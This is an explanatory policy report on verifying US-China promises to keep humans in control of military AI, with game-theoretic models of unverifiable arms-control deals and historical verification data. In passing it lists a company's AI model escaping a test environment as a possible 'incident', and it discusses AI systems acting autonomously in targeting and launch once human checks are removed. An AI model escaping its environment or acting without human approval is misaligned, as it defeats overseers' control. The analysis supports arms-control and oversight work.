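# Verifying military AI: checking capability and coupling, and what happens when states only declare

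## What would be verified, and what states have declared

Verification of military AI means checking whether a state keeps its promises about how its armed forces use artificial intelligence. It is part of arms control, which has dealt mostly with things inspectors can count, such as warheads, missiles and chemical stocks. Arms control now extends to software because the United States and China have started to make promises about it. Since 2024 the two governments have announced that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and that they will hold a dialogue on AI and open a line for AI incidents. According to an American cabinet member, their leaders have also agreed that AI will not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government has agreed to let the other check whether it keeps these promises.

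Armed forces already use AI widely. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, drones that maneuver and find targets autonomously, and routine office work. General-purpose AI now does some of these jobs, using models, such as large language models, that people can apply to many civilian and military tasks without rebuilding them. That flexibility makes verification harder. A missile in a silo has one use, and a satellite can photograph the silo, but satellite images of a data center can't show whether a language model there is drafting payroll letters or ranking targets.

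### What counts as verification

United Nations bodies define verification as collecting, collating and analyzing information to judge "whether a party is complying with its obligations". *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies this definition to AI and warns against confusing it with the computer science sense of the word, which is testing whether software behaves as expected. Even if an engineer showed that a targeting program works as its builders intended, a rival would still not know whether it breaks an agreement.

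Governments collect the evidence in two ways. They can use national technical means, which are satellites, signals interception and other intelligence tools, without the other side's cooperation. Cooperative monitoring needs the other side's permission, because inspectors have to enter a site, install sensors on equipment or receive data from its owner.

No method catches everything, and Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money can deceive inspectors. He takes his test of good verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense who negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear arms. Nitze asked only that, if the other side broke a treaty "in any militarily significant way", the United States would find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

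Under Nitze's standard, a government can tolerate small violations as long as it would notice a large one before the cheater could exploit it. The time between cheating and gaining an advantage is long for nuclear missiles, which a state has to build, test and deploy, but it may be very short for AI. Suppose a targeting program already runs on a military network and needs an officer's approval before it passes on an order. An engineer might remove the approval step with a software change, and a rival who had inspected the system in the spring could then conclude little about how it worked in the summer.

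Mittelsteadt adds the more modest goal of discouraging cheating, which even imperfect checks can help achieve if a would-be cheater cannot be sure of escaping discovery. He gives three reasons why even this is difficult for AI. Machine learning produces code that skilled engineers often cannot decipher. The code runs invisibly, so someone watching a drone fly cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering it. States also guard their algorithms closely because they expect an advantage from them. Arms control specialists call this last problem the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. Mittelsteadt had drones and similar machines in mind. A language model that serves many offices over a network is probably even harder to inspect, because there is no single machine to examine.

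### Capability and coupling

A promise about military AI can concern the AI's capability or its coupling. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it is connected to anything. Coupling is how directly the system's output leads to military action. It depends on the authority commanders give the system, its speed, the other systems it connects to, and the human checks between its output and the action.

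The second term, coupling, comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, compared technologies by how much slack they have. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, and operators have little chance to pause, substitute a part or improvise. A university is loosely coupled, so a failure in one department can be dealt with later. Perrow argued that when a tightly coupled system also has interactions too complex for anyone to foresee, some serious accidents are bound to happen, however good the staff.

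One language model can fall at very different points on this scale. An army might first use it to summarize intercepted messages. A mistake may mislead an analyst, but colleagues can still read the original messages. The army might then have the same model rank a list of vehicles as targets, with an officer approving or rejecting each one. The model would now be part of a decision support system, meaning software that sorts data and recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Finally, engineers might connect the model's output to an air-defense battery that fires when the model reports an attack, with no human in between. The model's capability is the same in all three cases. A foreign expert who obtained a copy would find the same file each time and could not tell from it how the army was using the model.

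The middle case is the most awkward, because the officer's role can shrink without disappearing, and an organization chart won't show the change. An officer with an hour and the source photographs is a real check, but one with twenty seconds and a long queue may approve almost everything. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the psychology behind this as automation bias, in which people who are overconfident in a machine become less likely to look for and catch its errors.

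Coupling can also be tight where capability is low. The same article describes Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system without machine learning. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and look for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up communication rockets carrying the order to strike the United States. The American Emergency Action Message system also relayed launch orders automatically, but only after a human had activated it. Specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, which suggests that a rival's coupling is hard to judge from outside.

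Nearly everything states have promised so far concerns coupling. They have said that humans will stay in control, but they have not offered to limit how capable their models become. Capability still matters to a rival, because a state with a very capable model may need only new software and new orders to couple it tightly.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

A declaration is a state's public or diplomatic statement of what it does or will not do, with no agreed way for others to check it. The broadest one on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. China was not among the first to do so.

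States that endorse the declaration accept, among other things, that armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Each government decides for itself what makes a chain of command responsible, and no outside body reviews that decision. The declaration is a voluntary political text, not a treaty, so endorsing it creates no new legal duty. The article classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. On this reading, the declaration is valuable because it starts to build shared norms for responsible behavior.

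The first promise between Washington and Beijing was much narrower. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout (the government's own summary of the meeting), as quoted by Lonergan. Their political statement contained no timetable, no definition of control and no procedure for showing that the control exists.

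The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not what leads up to it. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of national policy, had gone further. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* records its promise that humans would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a president with minutes to act on an AI-written assessment that missiles are on their way still makes the decision personally. That would satisfy the Lima sentence, but whether it would satisfy the American policy depends on what the humans who handled the warning did before it reached the president. The Lima sentence also would not entitle China to ask how far AI had entered American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of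 attack and carry orders to nuclear forces.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Shortly before the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would also serve as a channel for notifying each other of AI-related national security incidents. Lonergan reports that Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which listed the dialogue and the channel among the results. Xinhua, the Chinese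 state news agency, published its own list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The American document's terminology needs explaining because the US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. President Donald Trump made the change official on September 29 with an executive order, announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies are to use the new term in official documents and communications. Existing laws keep their wording, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.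 When American officials speak of SI in a weapon, they mean ordinary military AI, not the hypothetical system far better than people at almost everything that researchers have long called "superintelligence".

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese sentences next to each other. They match almost phrase for phrase, with these differences:

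| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides agree "on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Most of this is trivial, but the difference in names is a little odder. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology SI. Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The two governments therefore gave different public accounts of a point that anyone can check by reading both documents. Nothing of military importance depends on the difference, but the two sides would start any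 later argument over what counts as an SI incident with different terms, one of them still awaiting a legal definition in September.

In September, Beijing stated human control of AI as a principle, but the two governments did not list it as a joint commitment. In a separate readout of the meeting between Xi and Trump, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" and wrote that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Neither phrase appears in Xinhua's list of eight agreed outcomes or in the American text on the dialogue and the channel.

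Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz observed at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what notice each side would have to give the other. The word could cover a company's model that escapes from a test environment, a criminal group's AI-assisted hacking, or a naval drone that fires at the wrong ship. The last might not belong to the AI channel. Xinhua reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* confirms that both governments announced faster work on it. An officer who needs to explain a weapon malfunction could therefore have two channels to choose from, or could find that the staff of each thought the other was responsible.

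Whatever its scope, the channel carries only what the sender chooses to send, and a government that had secretly given an AI system authority to fire would have no reason to report it. The history of Cold War hotlines is relevant to a separate question, whether such lines calm a crisis once it has started. Lonergan writes that the dialogue and the channel come with no enforcement or verification, would not restrain AI development in either country, and are not arms control. She thinks it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures. Writing on November 6, six weeks after the summit, she was still asking what purpose the agreement might serve.

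### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent, back from the trip, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three different descriptions of the understanding from that interview. Bessent said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

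These would be three different promises. "Any military decisions" covers even the choice of a supply route or a single drone strike. "Major military actions" covers much less and leaves AI free to act alone below a threshold that Bessent did not specify. Each state would presumably set its own threshold, and an attacker may consider an action minor that the side under attack considers major. The third version covers only the launch, so a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose every target until evening without breaking the promise.

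"Involved" is even looser. A person might be involved by studying each target and ordering each strike, by holding a veto for ten seconds, or by having written the system's rules a year earlier. Bessent's first version also implies that the AI makes the decision and a human joins in, which is weaker than a rule that humans decide. This may be reading too much into a television interview, but a spoken summary by the treasury secretary is not a treaty, and it gives an inspector nothing precise to compare with the facts. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" without naming any.

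Press accounts of what Xi said in Shenzhen are more general. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called for the technology to remain under human control, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that he urged the two countries to address AI security risks. These reports fit Bessent's account, but they do not settle whether Beijing accepts the word "major" or how it would interpret it. Trump used the occasion to oppose global AI regulation, so his side seems unlikely to propose an international inspection body. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Verifying it would require checking coupling inside two of the world's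 most secretive military organizations.

Bessent, who announced a promise about China's coupling, also described China's capability as a threat in the interview. He said that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. He insisted that the competition would not affect the military understanding, and he may be right.

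### Why an unchecked promise might be dangerous, or might not

A state's promise to keep humans in charge may be believed even if nobody can check it, as long as breaking it would be against the state's own interests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives several reasons why it would be. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and handing the decision to a machine would limit their control. Military organizations test their equipment and want it to work. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability, gains little by rushing its response. On this view, the United States and China would keep humans in charge whether or not they had promised to, and inspectors would only confirm that they were doing so.

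By the same argument, a state that fears losing its retaliatory force has more reason to automate, so its promise is least believable when its rival is strongest. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government linked military AI to distrust, warning of "strategic miscalculation" and the "undermining of strategic mutual trust".

According to the thesis that unchecked declarations are dangerous, suspicion lasts because neither side can check the other's promise through inspections or data exchanges. Military planners therefore prepare for the worst case, for instance by assuming that the rival's AI can already fire without a human. This planning leads either to coercion, in which a state uses threats, sanctions, sabotage or limited force to make the other stop, reveal or give up something, or to forces on both sides so ready to react that an ambiguous event, such as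 a software fault or a misread radar track, becomes a near miss, an event that could have led to unintended war but did not. Peace is then a brittle standoff that one such event could break. Each step in this argument could fail, however. Governments may learn enough from national technical means to calm themselves, they may live with a suspicion for decades, or they may plan for the worst and never act on the plan.

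## Formal models of promises that cannot be checked

Game theorists have studied when rivals can rely on each other's promises, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Their models leave out a great deal, but they give exact conditions under which a promise holds without inspections. The most useful model for military AI is in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Arming helps a state get its way in a dispute, but rivals could save the money by agreeing on the outcome that arming would produce. The paper tries to explain why agreements to limit arms are nevertheless rare, even though the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

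The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. They ask why states so often refuse.

### The bargaining game

Two states, A and B, divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. It is worth 1 in every period. A monitors B, which might arm.

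A moves first in each period. It can take a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offer B a share. B then decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B rejects the offer, the game ends in conflict. If B accepts, it takes its share and decides whether to invest in arming, which A cannot observe directly. Investing costs B a little and has a small chance of success. If it fails, B has to invest again next period to retry. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, and from then on A has to offer B more to avoid a conflict.

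At the start of the next period, A may receive a report that B invested. While B does not allow monitoring, such reports can come only from spies and national technical means, which miss some cheating. Inspectors or data exchanges would miss less. A never receives such a report if B has kept its word.

The costly action can be almost anything A might do on its own to preserve its relative power. Coe and Vaynman list invasion, limited strikes, covert attempts to overthrow B's government, sanctions, and counter-arming. Sabotaging a data center would also fit. They treat all of these as equivalent because each is expensive and meant to stop B from gaining on A. This definition lets them apply one model to very different periods of history, but it makes their predictions imprecise. A prediction of "conflict" between the United States and China could mean ten more years of military spending or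 a missile strike.

In their Proposition 1, if there is no deal, B stays closed to monitoring and arms whenever it can. A may respond with the costly action, because arming shifts power toward B and uses up resources that the two states could otherwise divide. A acts if these losses are large enough and otherwise tolerates the arming.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because inspectors would learn things that could help A in a conflict. B isn't trying to hide its arming, since A knows B's incentives and already expects it to arm. A government that refuses inspections may therefore be keeping its promise, as Iraq was when American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons.

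### When a bare promise holds

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal means that B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. They call it a closed deal if B remains closed to monitoring. A closed deal is the closest thing in the model to a declaration, except that A rewards B for complying. The United States and China have announced no reward for keeping humans in charge of military AI, though each may regard the other's restraint as its reward.

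If A catches B investing, or B turns out to be armed, the generous offers stop and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal. According to Proposition 2, a closed deal is possible if and only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δλ × (W − P)

The symbols have these meanings. The values on the right belong to an illustrative case and do not come from Coe and Vaynman.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
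|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of investment makes B newly armed | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.1 |
| W | Value to B of being armed | 9 |
| P | Value to B if the deal collapses | 3 |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |
| τ | Chance per period that A's own intelligence catches an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be found |

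The right side of the inequality is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is the deterrent, since B loses the surplus if A finds out. A finds out if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and A's intelligence detects the attempt. The promise holds if the deterrent is at least as large as the temptation, regardless of B's honesty or A's trust.

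### A worked case

With a discount factor of 0.9, the disputed goods are worth 10 in total over all future periods. Suppose a conflict would be worth 6 to A and 3 to B, and would destroy the remaining 1.

Without a deal, B arms, because investing 0.1 in one period brings an expected gain of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.1 × 6). If A allows this, B's repeated investments would use up an expected 0.53 over time, leaving 9.47 for the two states to share. B could expect at least 3.74 from arming in peace, even if A offered it nothing in the meantime, and A could get 6 by acting now. Together these come to at least 9.74, more than the 9.47 available, so no peaceful division satisfies both states and the result is conflict.

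A deal would avoid the loss of 1 that conflict causes. B's temptation to break it is 0.54 − 0.1, or 0.44. The deterrent is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), where τ is the chance that A's intelligence would catch cheating in each period. An unmonitored promise therefore holds only if τ is at least about 0.43, where the deterrent equals the temptation.

If B cheated and kept investing, it would still become armed before A caught it about one time in five. B keeps the promise because cheating is not worth the risk at those odds. This meets Mittelsteadt's modest goal of discouraging cheating, but a government that held to Nitze's standard of detecting it in time might not accept that chance of failure.

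The value of being armed also matters, though less simply than one might expect:

| Value to B of being armed | A's response without a deal | Detection rate needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Costly action | 43% |
| 8 | Tolerates the arming | 65% |
| 6 | Tolerates the arming | 29% |
| 5 | Tolerates the arming | 8% |

When the value falls from 9 to 8, the promise becomes harder to sustain. A no longer worries enough about B's arming to fight over it, so B risks losing only A's generous offers if it cheats. As the value falls further, B is less tempted to cheat, and weak intelligence is enough to sustain the promise. Below about 4.6, the promise holds without any intelligence, and below about 4.1, B would not arm even if it had promised nothing.

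In the model, coercion follows when a promise fails, but the threat of coercion also makes some promises hold. This complicates the thesis that unchecked declarations are dangerous because they lead to coercion.

A bare promise can thus hold where intelligence is good or where cheating gains little. The great powers limited their battleships between the world wars without inspections because spies could watch a ship under construction for years. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic about AI, warning that agreements without credible verification may bring limited security benefits. Coe and Vaynman's conditions suggest that some bare promises about AI will hold better than others, since a state would gain very different amounts by breaking a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons than by breaking a promise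 not to let it pick targets for drones.

Coe and Vaynman extend the model to the case where both states can arm, as the United States and China can. They find much the same pattern, except that the surplus from the deal must now outweigh both states' temptations to cheat combined. For a surplus of a given size, each state therefore needs better intelligence about the other than it would if only one of them could cheat.

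### Why more access can break a deal

If A's intelligence is too weak for a closed deal, B can let inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. They prove that if this access doesn't affect how either side would fare in a conflict, some open deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The monitoring does not have to be perfect. B has no reason to refuse, because the deal leaves it better off and the inspections don't weaken its position in a conflict.

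Inspections involve a transparency–security trade-off. A visit to a base to look for banned weapons can also show where the guards stand, how many of the permitted weapons work, and which building to bomb. In the model, access makes conflict more attractive to A, the inspecting state, and worse for B, the inspected state. A deal with inspections therefore carries a risk that a deal without them does not, because A might use what its inspectors have learned to attack B. B can foresee this, and might expel the inspectors and start arming first.

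The worked case shows how little room this can leave. B could always bar inspectors and arm, so the deal has to be worth about 3.5 to B to prevent that, which leaves at most 6.5 of the total of 10 for A. If the inspectors' discoveries raise the value of conflict to A from 6 to 7, A does better by attacking than by honoring the deal, even if B has complied perfectly and A knows it. Even a smaller leak, which raises A's value in conflict to 6.4 and lowers B's to 2.6, means A has to catch cheating 48% of the time instead of 43%, because B now gains more by arming itself out of a weak position.

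Inspectors therefore need enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The plants that produce the material are large and few, so inspectors can stay away from most military sites. Engineers could make bombs on a small scale at many bases and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit all of those bases. Inspection is also safer for a state with a free press and privately owned factories, because it has fewer secrets to lose than a state whose army runs the factories.

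Governments have made their promises about coupling, which by this reasoning should be harder to inspect than capability. To confirm that an officer still approves each target, an inspector would probably need access to a military network that also holds target lists, intelligence sources and rules of engagement. An inspector checking how a company trained a large model could do much of the work in a commercial data center, where most of the secrets are the company's.

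Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic about verification in one special case, a state project to build superintelligence in the older sense of the word. They argue that such a project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, the two conditions under which verification has worked before. A language model that an army also uses for payroll meets neither condition.

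Better-designed inspections can soften the trade-off. In the 1980s, American negotiators working on a treaty with the Soviet Union to ban intermediate-range missiles devised a sensor for a factory gate. It showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. Coe and Vaynman also consider a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. This would solve the problem in principle, but each state would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that its rival's spies had not infiltrated it.

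### Where military AI departs from the model

Coe and Vaynman assume that A learns at once when B has succeeded in arming, because a newly strong state wants its rival to know so that it can demand more. This may be true of capability, since a government with a much better model has some reason to show it off. It is less plausible for coupling. A government that took the officer out of an air-defense system would gain seconds in a battle, but announcing the change would mainly reveal that it had broken its word. If it kept quiet, A would lose the part of the deterrent that comes from automatic discovery. A could also never rule out that the change had already happened, and the brittle-standoff thesis depends on this lasting doubt.

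They also assume that B arms slowly compared with A's ability to react, and the worked case is very sensitive to this. A period is roughly the time A needs to notice and act. If B's chance of success per period rises from 10% to 15%, the detection rate needed rises from 43% to 75%. At 20%, even certain detection is not enough, because B would too often finish before A could respond. Building a missile force takes many periods, but a software change that tightens coupling may take less than one, so even good intelligence may come too late.

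Coe and Vaynman also assume that A may miss cheating but never sees cheating that did not happen. They acknowledge that false reports make deals harder to sustain, since a state that complies may still be punished, though they expect a modest number to leave their results broadly intact. But if the worked case includes a 5% chance per period of a false report, and A punishes it like a true one, the detection rate needed rises from 43% to about 73%.

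Other features of AI could make promises easier to keep. The analysis applies only if B would want to arm without a deal. Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which it would not, because no deal would be needed. That case may apply to human control over nuclear launch, since leaders gain little by handing the decision to a machine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about superintelligence, finding that under certain conditions a state serves its own interest by introducing a moratorium. Under those conditions, the state would have no temptation to cheat, and inspectors would need to do little more than confirm this.

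*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model built specifically for AI that includes the passage of time. In it, two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. Both pay for monitoring. If the trailing country secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so the leader has about that long to discover the breach and restart. With Gan's illustrative values, a 32% chance of discovery within those 12 months is enough to deter cheating.

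Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, keeps growing during the pause, so the same secret project would take 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leader then has less time to discover the project and needs more intensive monitoring, which costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the price of monitoring postpones this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

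These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and leaves out the security cost of transparency, so the real limits could be tighter. Deterrence in this model still leaves a lot of risk, because a country that cheated despite the 32% chance of discovery would succeed 68% of the time. The more durable result is that monitoring that is sufficient when two governments sign an agreement may not be sufficient two years later, even if both have complied. This result applies to capability but not to coupling, because taking a human out of an existing system requires hardly any extra compute.

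### Promises about future power

Some promises would fail even if inspectors could see everything. This idea comes from the study of why wars happen. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a settlement both would like, because no authority above them can enforce it. Political scientists call this second reason the commitment problem.

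*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how a shift in power can lead to war even when neither state has lied about its forces or misunderstood the other's. Suppose one state is weak now but will be much stronger next year. To avoid a war, it has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting today. Everything it has this year may not be enough, so it must also promise concessions later. But both states know that the rising state will demand more once it is strong enough, so the rival attacks while it still has the advantage.

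Powell finds that war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning what the states would save by not fighting. In his version of Fearon's model, if both states care enough about the future, this happens whenever

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's probability of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the goods, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If it would destroy half, no increase is enough, because Δ would have to exceed 100%. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so the condition predicts peace between the United States and China as long as each expects any fight to go nuclear. The prediction weakens if a government believes it could keep a strike or a cyberattack limited, because it would then expect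 a much smaller d.

Verification cannot solve this problem, since inspectors can report what a state's AI is connected to today but not what its government will want once its AI is far better. Knowing more may even make war more likely. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways around the problem for an American government that seems about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. It explores measures that would make rivals more confident that the United States would not trample on their interests, in the hope that they would then not start a war. The measures would have to be hard to undo, because Powell's rising state cannot make a mere statement of good intentions credible.

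The commitment problem also underlies the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman argue that hidden arming leads to conflict only because the monitoring state cannot commit to not exploiting what its inspectors learn. If it could, the other state would let inspectors in and its arming would no longer be hidden.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Powell's states grow stronger whether they choose to or not, for instance because their economies grow. Connecting AI to weapons is a choice, which changes the analysis. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that if a rival can see a military investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. If the rival might not see it, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, so it could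 attack a state that has kept its promise. This is the strongest support in the formal literature for the brittle-standoff thesis, because in this model the inability to check creates the danger.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models such suspicions over time. One state works on a nuclear weapon while another gets imperfect information about its progress. The observer holds off attacking until success seems imminent. Chance matters a great deal, because the program may advance suddenly and the observer may learn of it late. The weapon can arrive as a surprise, a crisis can break out over suspected progress, and the observer may start a "mistaken" preventive war. The waiting produces long quiet periods, so years of calm under an unchecked promise are weak evidence that the promise is safe. For AI, there may be no obvious point at which success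 is imminent. A nuclear program has to accumulate material and build a device, but an observer has no comparable sign that a rival is about to let a model fire without approval.

Better intelligence does not always help in Bas and Coe's model. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes their warning that improved intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack preventively can all have counterintuitive effects, and that a measure that discourages one potential proliferator may encourage another. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, better intelligence about cheating always makes a closed deal easier to sustain. The two results are compatible, but they suggest caution about assuming that surveillance can replace an agreement without drawbacks.

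In later work on nuclear deals, Bas and Coe found that states can reach a deal only if damaging conflict would occur without it, and that they are most likely to reach one when the program is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the program is worth more by then, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A state that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and continue its program. If military AI follows the same pattern, a government whose systems are improving quickly has a reason to delay binding limits, and it can easily do so by making vague declarations.

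The models of preventive war discussed so far mostly assume that the two states have a real conflict of interest. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead models states that do not know whether their interests conflict. If the declining state hedges, by containing the rising state to a limited degree without going to war, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. This makes cooperative behavior believable enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the shift in power is large, though the two states still compete. Export controls or moderate counter-arming might work this way between Washington and Beijing, but Coe and Vaynman would count counter-arming as a costly action and therefore as a failure.

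It is also unclear whether leaders see AI as the kind of power shift these models describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to fight over it, because policymakers without concrete evidence would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because a war against a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. This argument is weaker for AI that already selects targets, because generals know that it exists and is dangerous.

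Every model here assumes two governments that are ready to bargain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that such readiness is rare. Leaders have seen no recent crisis frightening enough to make the lack of an agreement look dangerous. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow also have to worry that if they seem eager for arms control, the other side will demand concessions in an unrelated dispute in return.

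## How often arms control agreements have been verified

Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that states will often do without inspections, either because spies and satellites see enough or because inspectors would learn too much. The history of arms control gives some idea of how often governments have done without them, and for which weapons.

### The Uppsala data

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden maintain a database of arms control agreements since 1817, when Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes. They released it in June 2024 and expanded it a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, the centre held a two-day online research sprint to draw lessons for AI. More than 20 teams took part, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Their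 results are preliminary, and the teams did not always count the same way.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, written at the sprint by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what a state reports. Under demonstrated compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Under consultation, states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows. The lowest level, no oversight, is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements. The American and Chinese promises about AI are therefore not unusual in lacking verification. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 would probably count as consultation.

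The 40% is a share of agreements, so a pact between two neighbors counts as much as a ban that most countries have joined. A heading in the team's article gives the figure as 40% of all regulated weapons, which a count of agreements cannot show.

The team found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Counting only new agreements overstates the decline in verification, because inspectors keep working under old ones. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem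 and Maheshwari, 2026).

Tefera and colleagues attribute the peak to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". They also write that the most durable inspections began when adversaries had no other way to detect cheating, which sounds more like distrust. Their count does not test either explanation.

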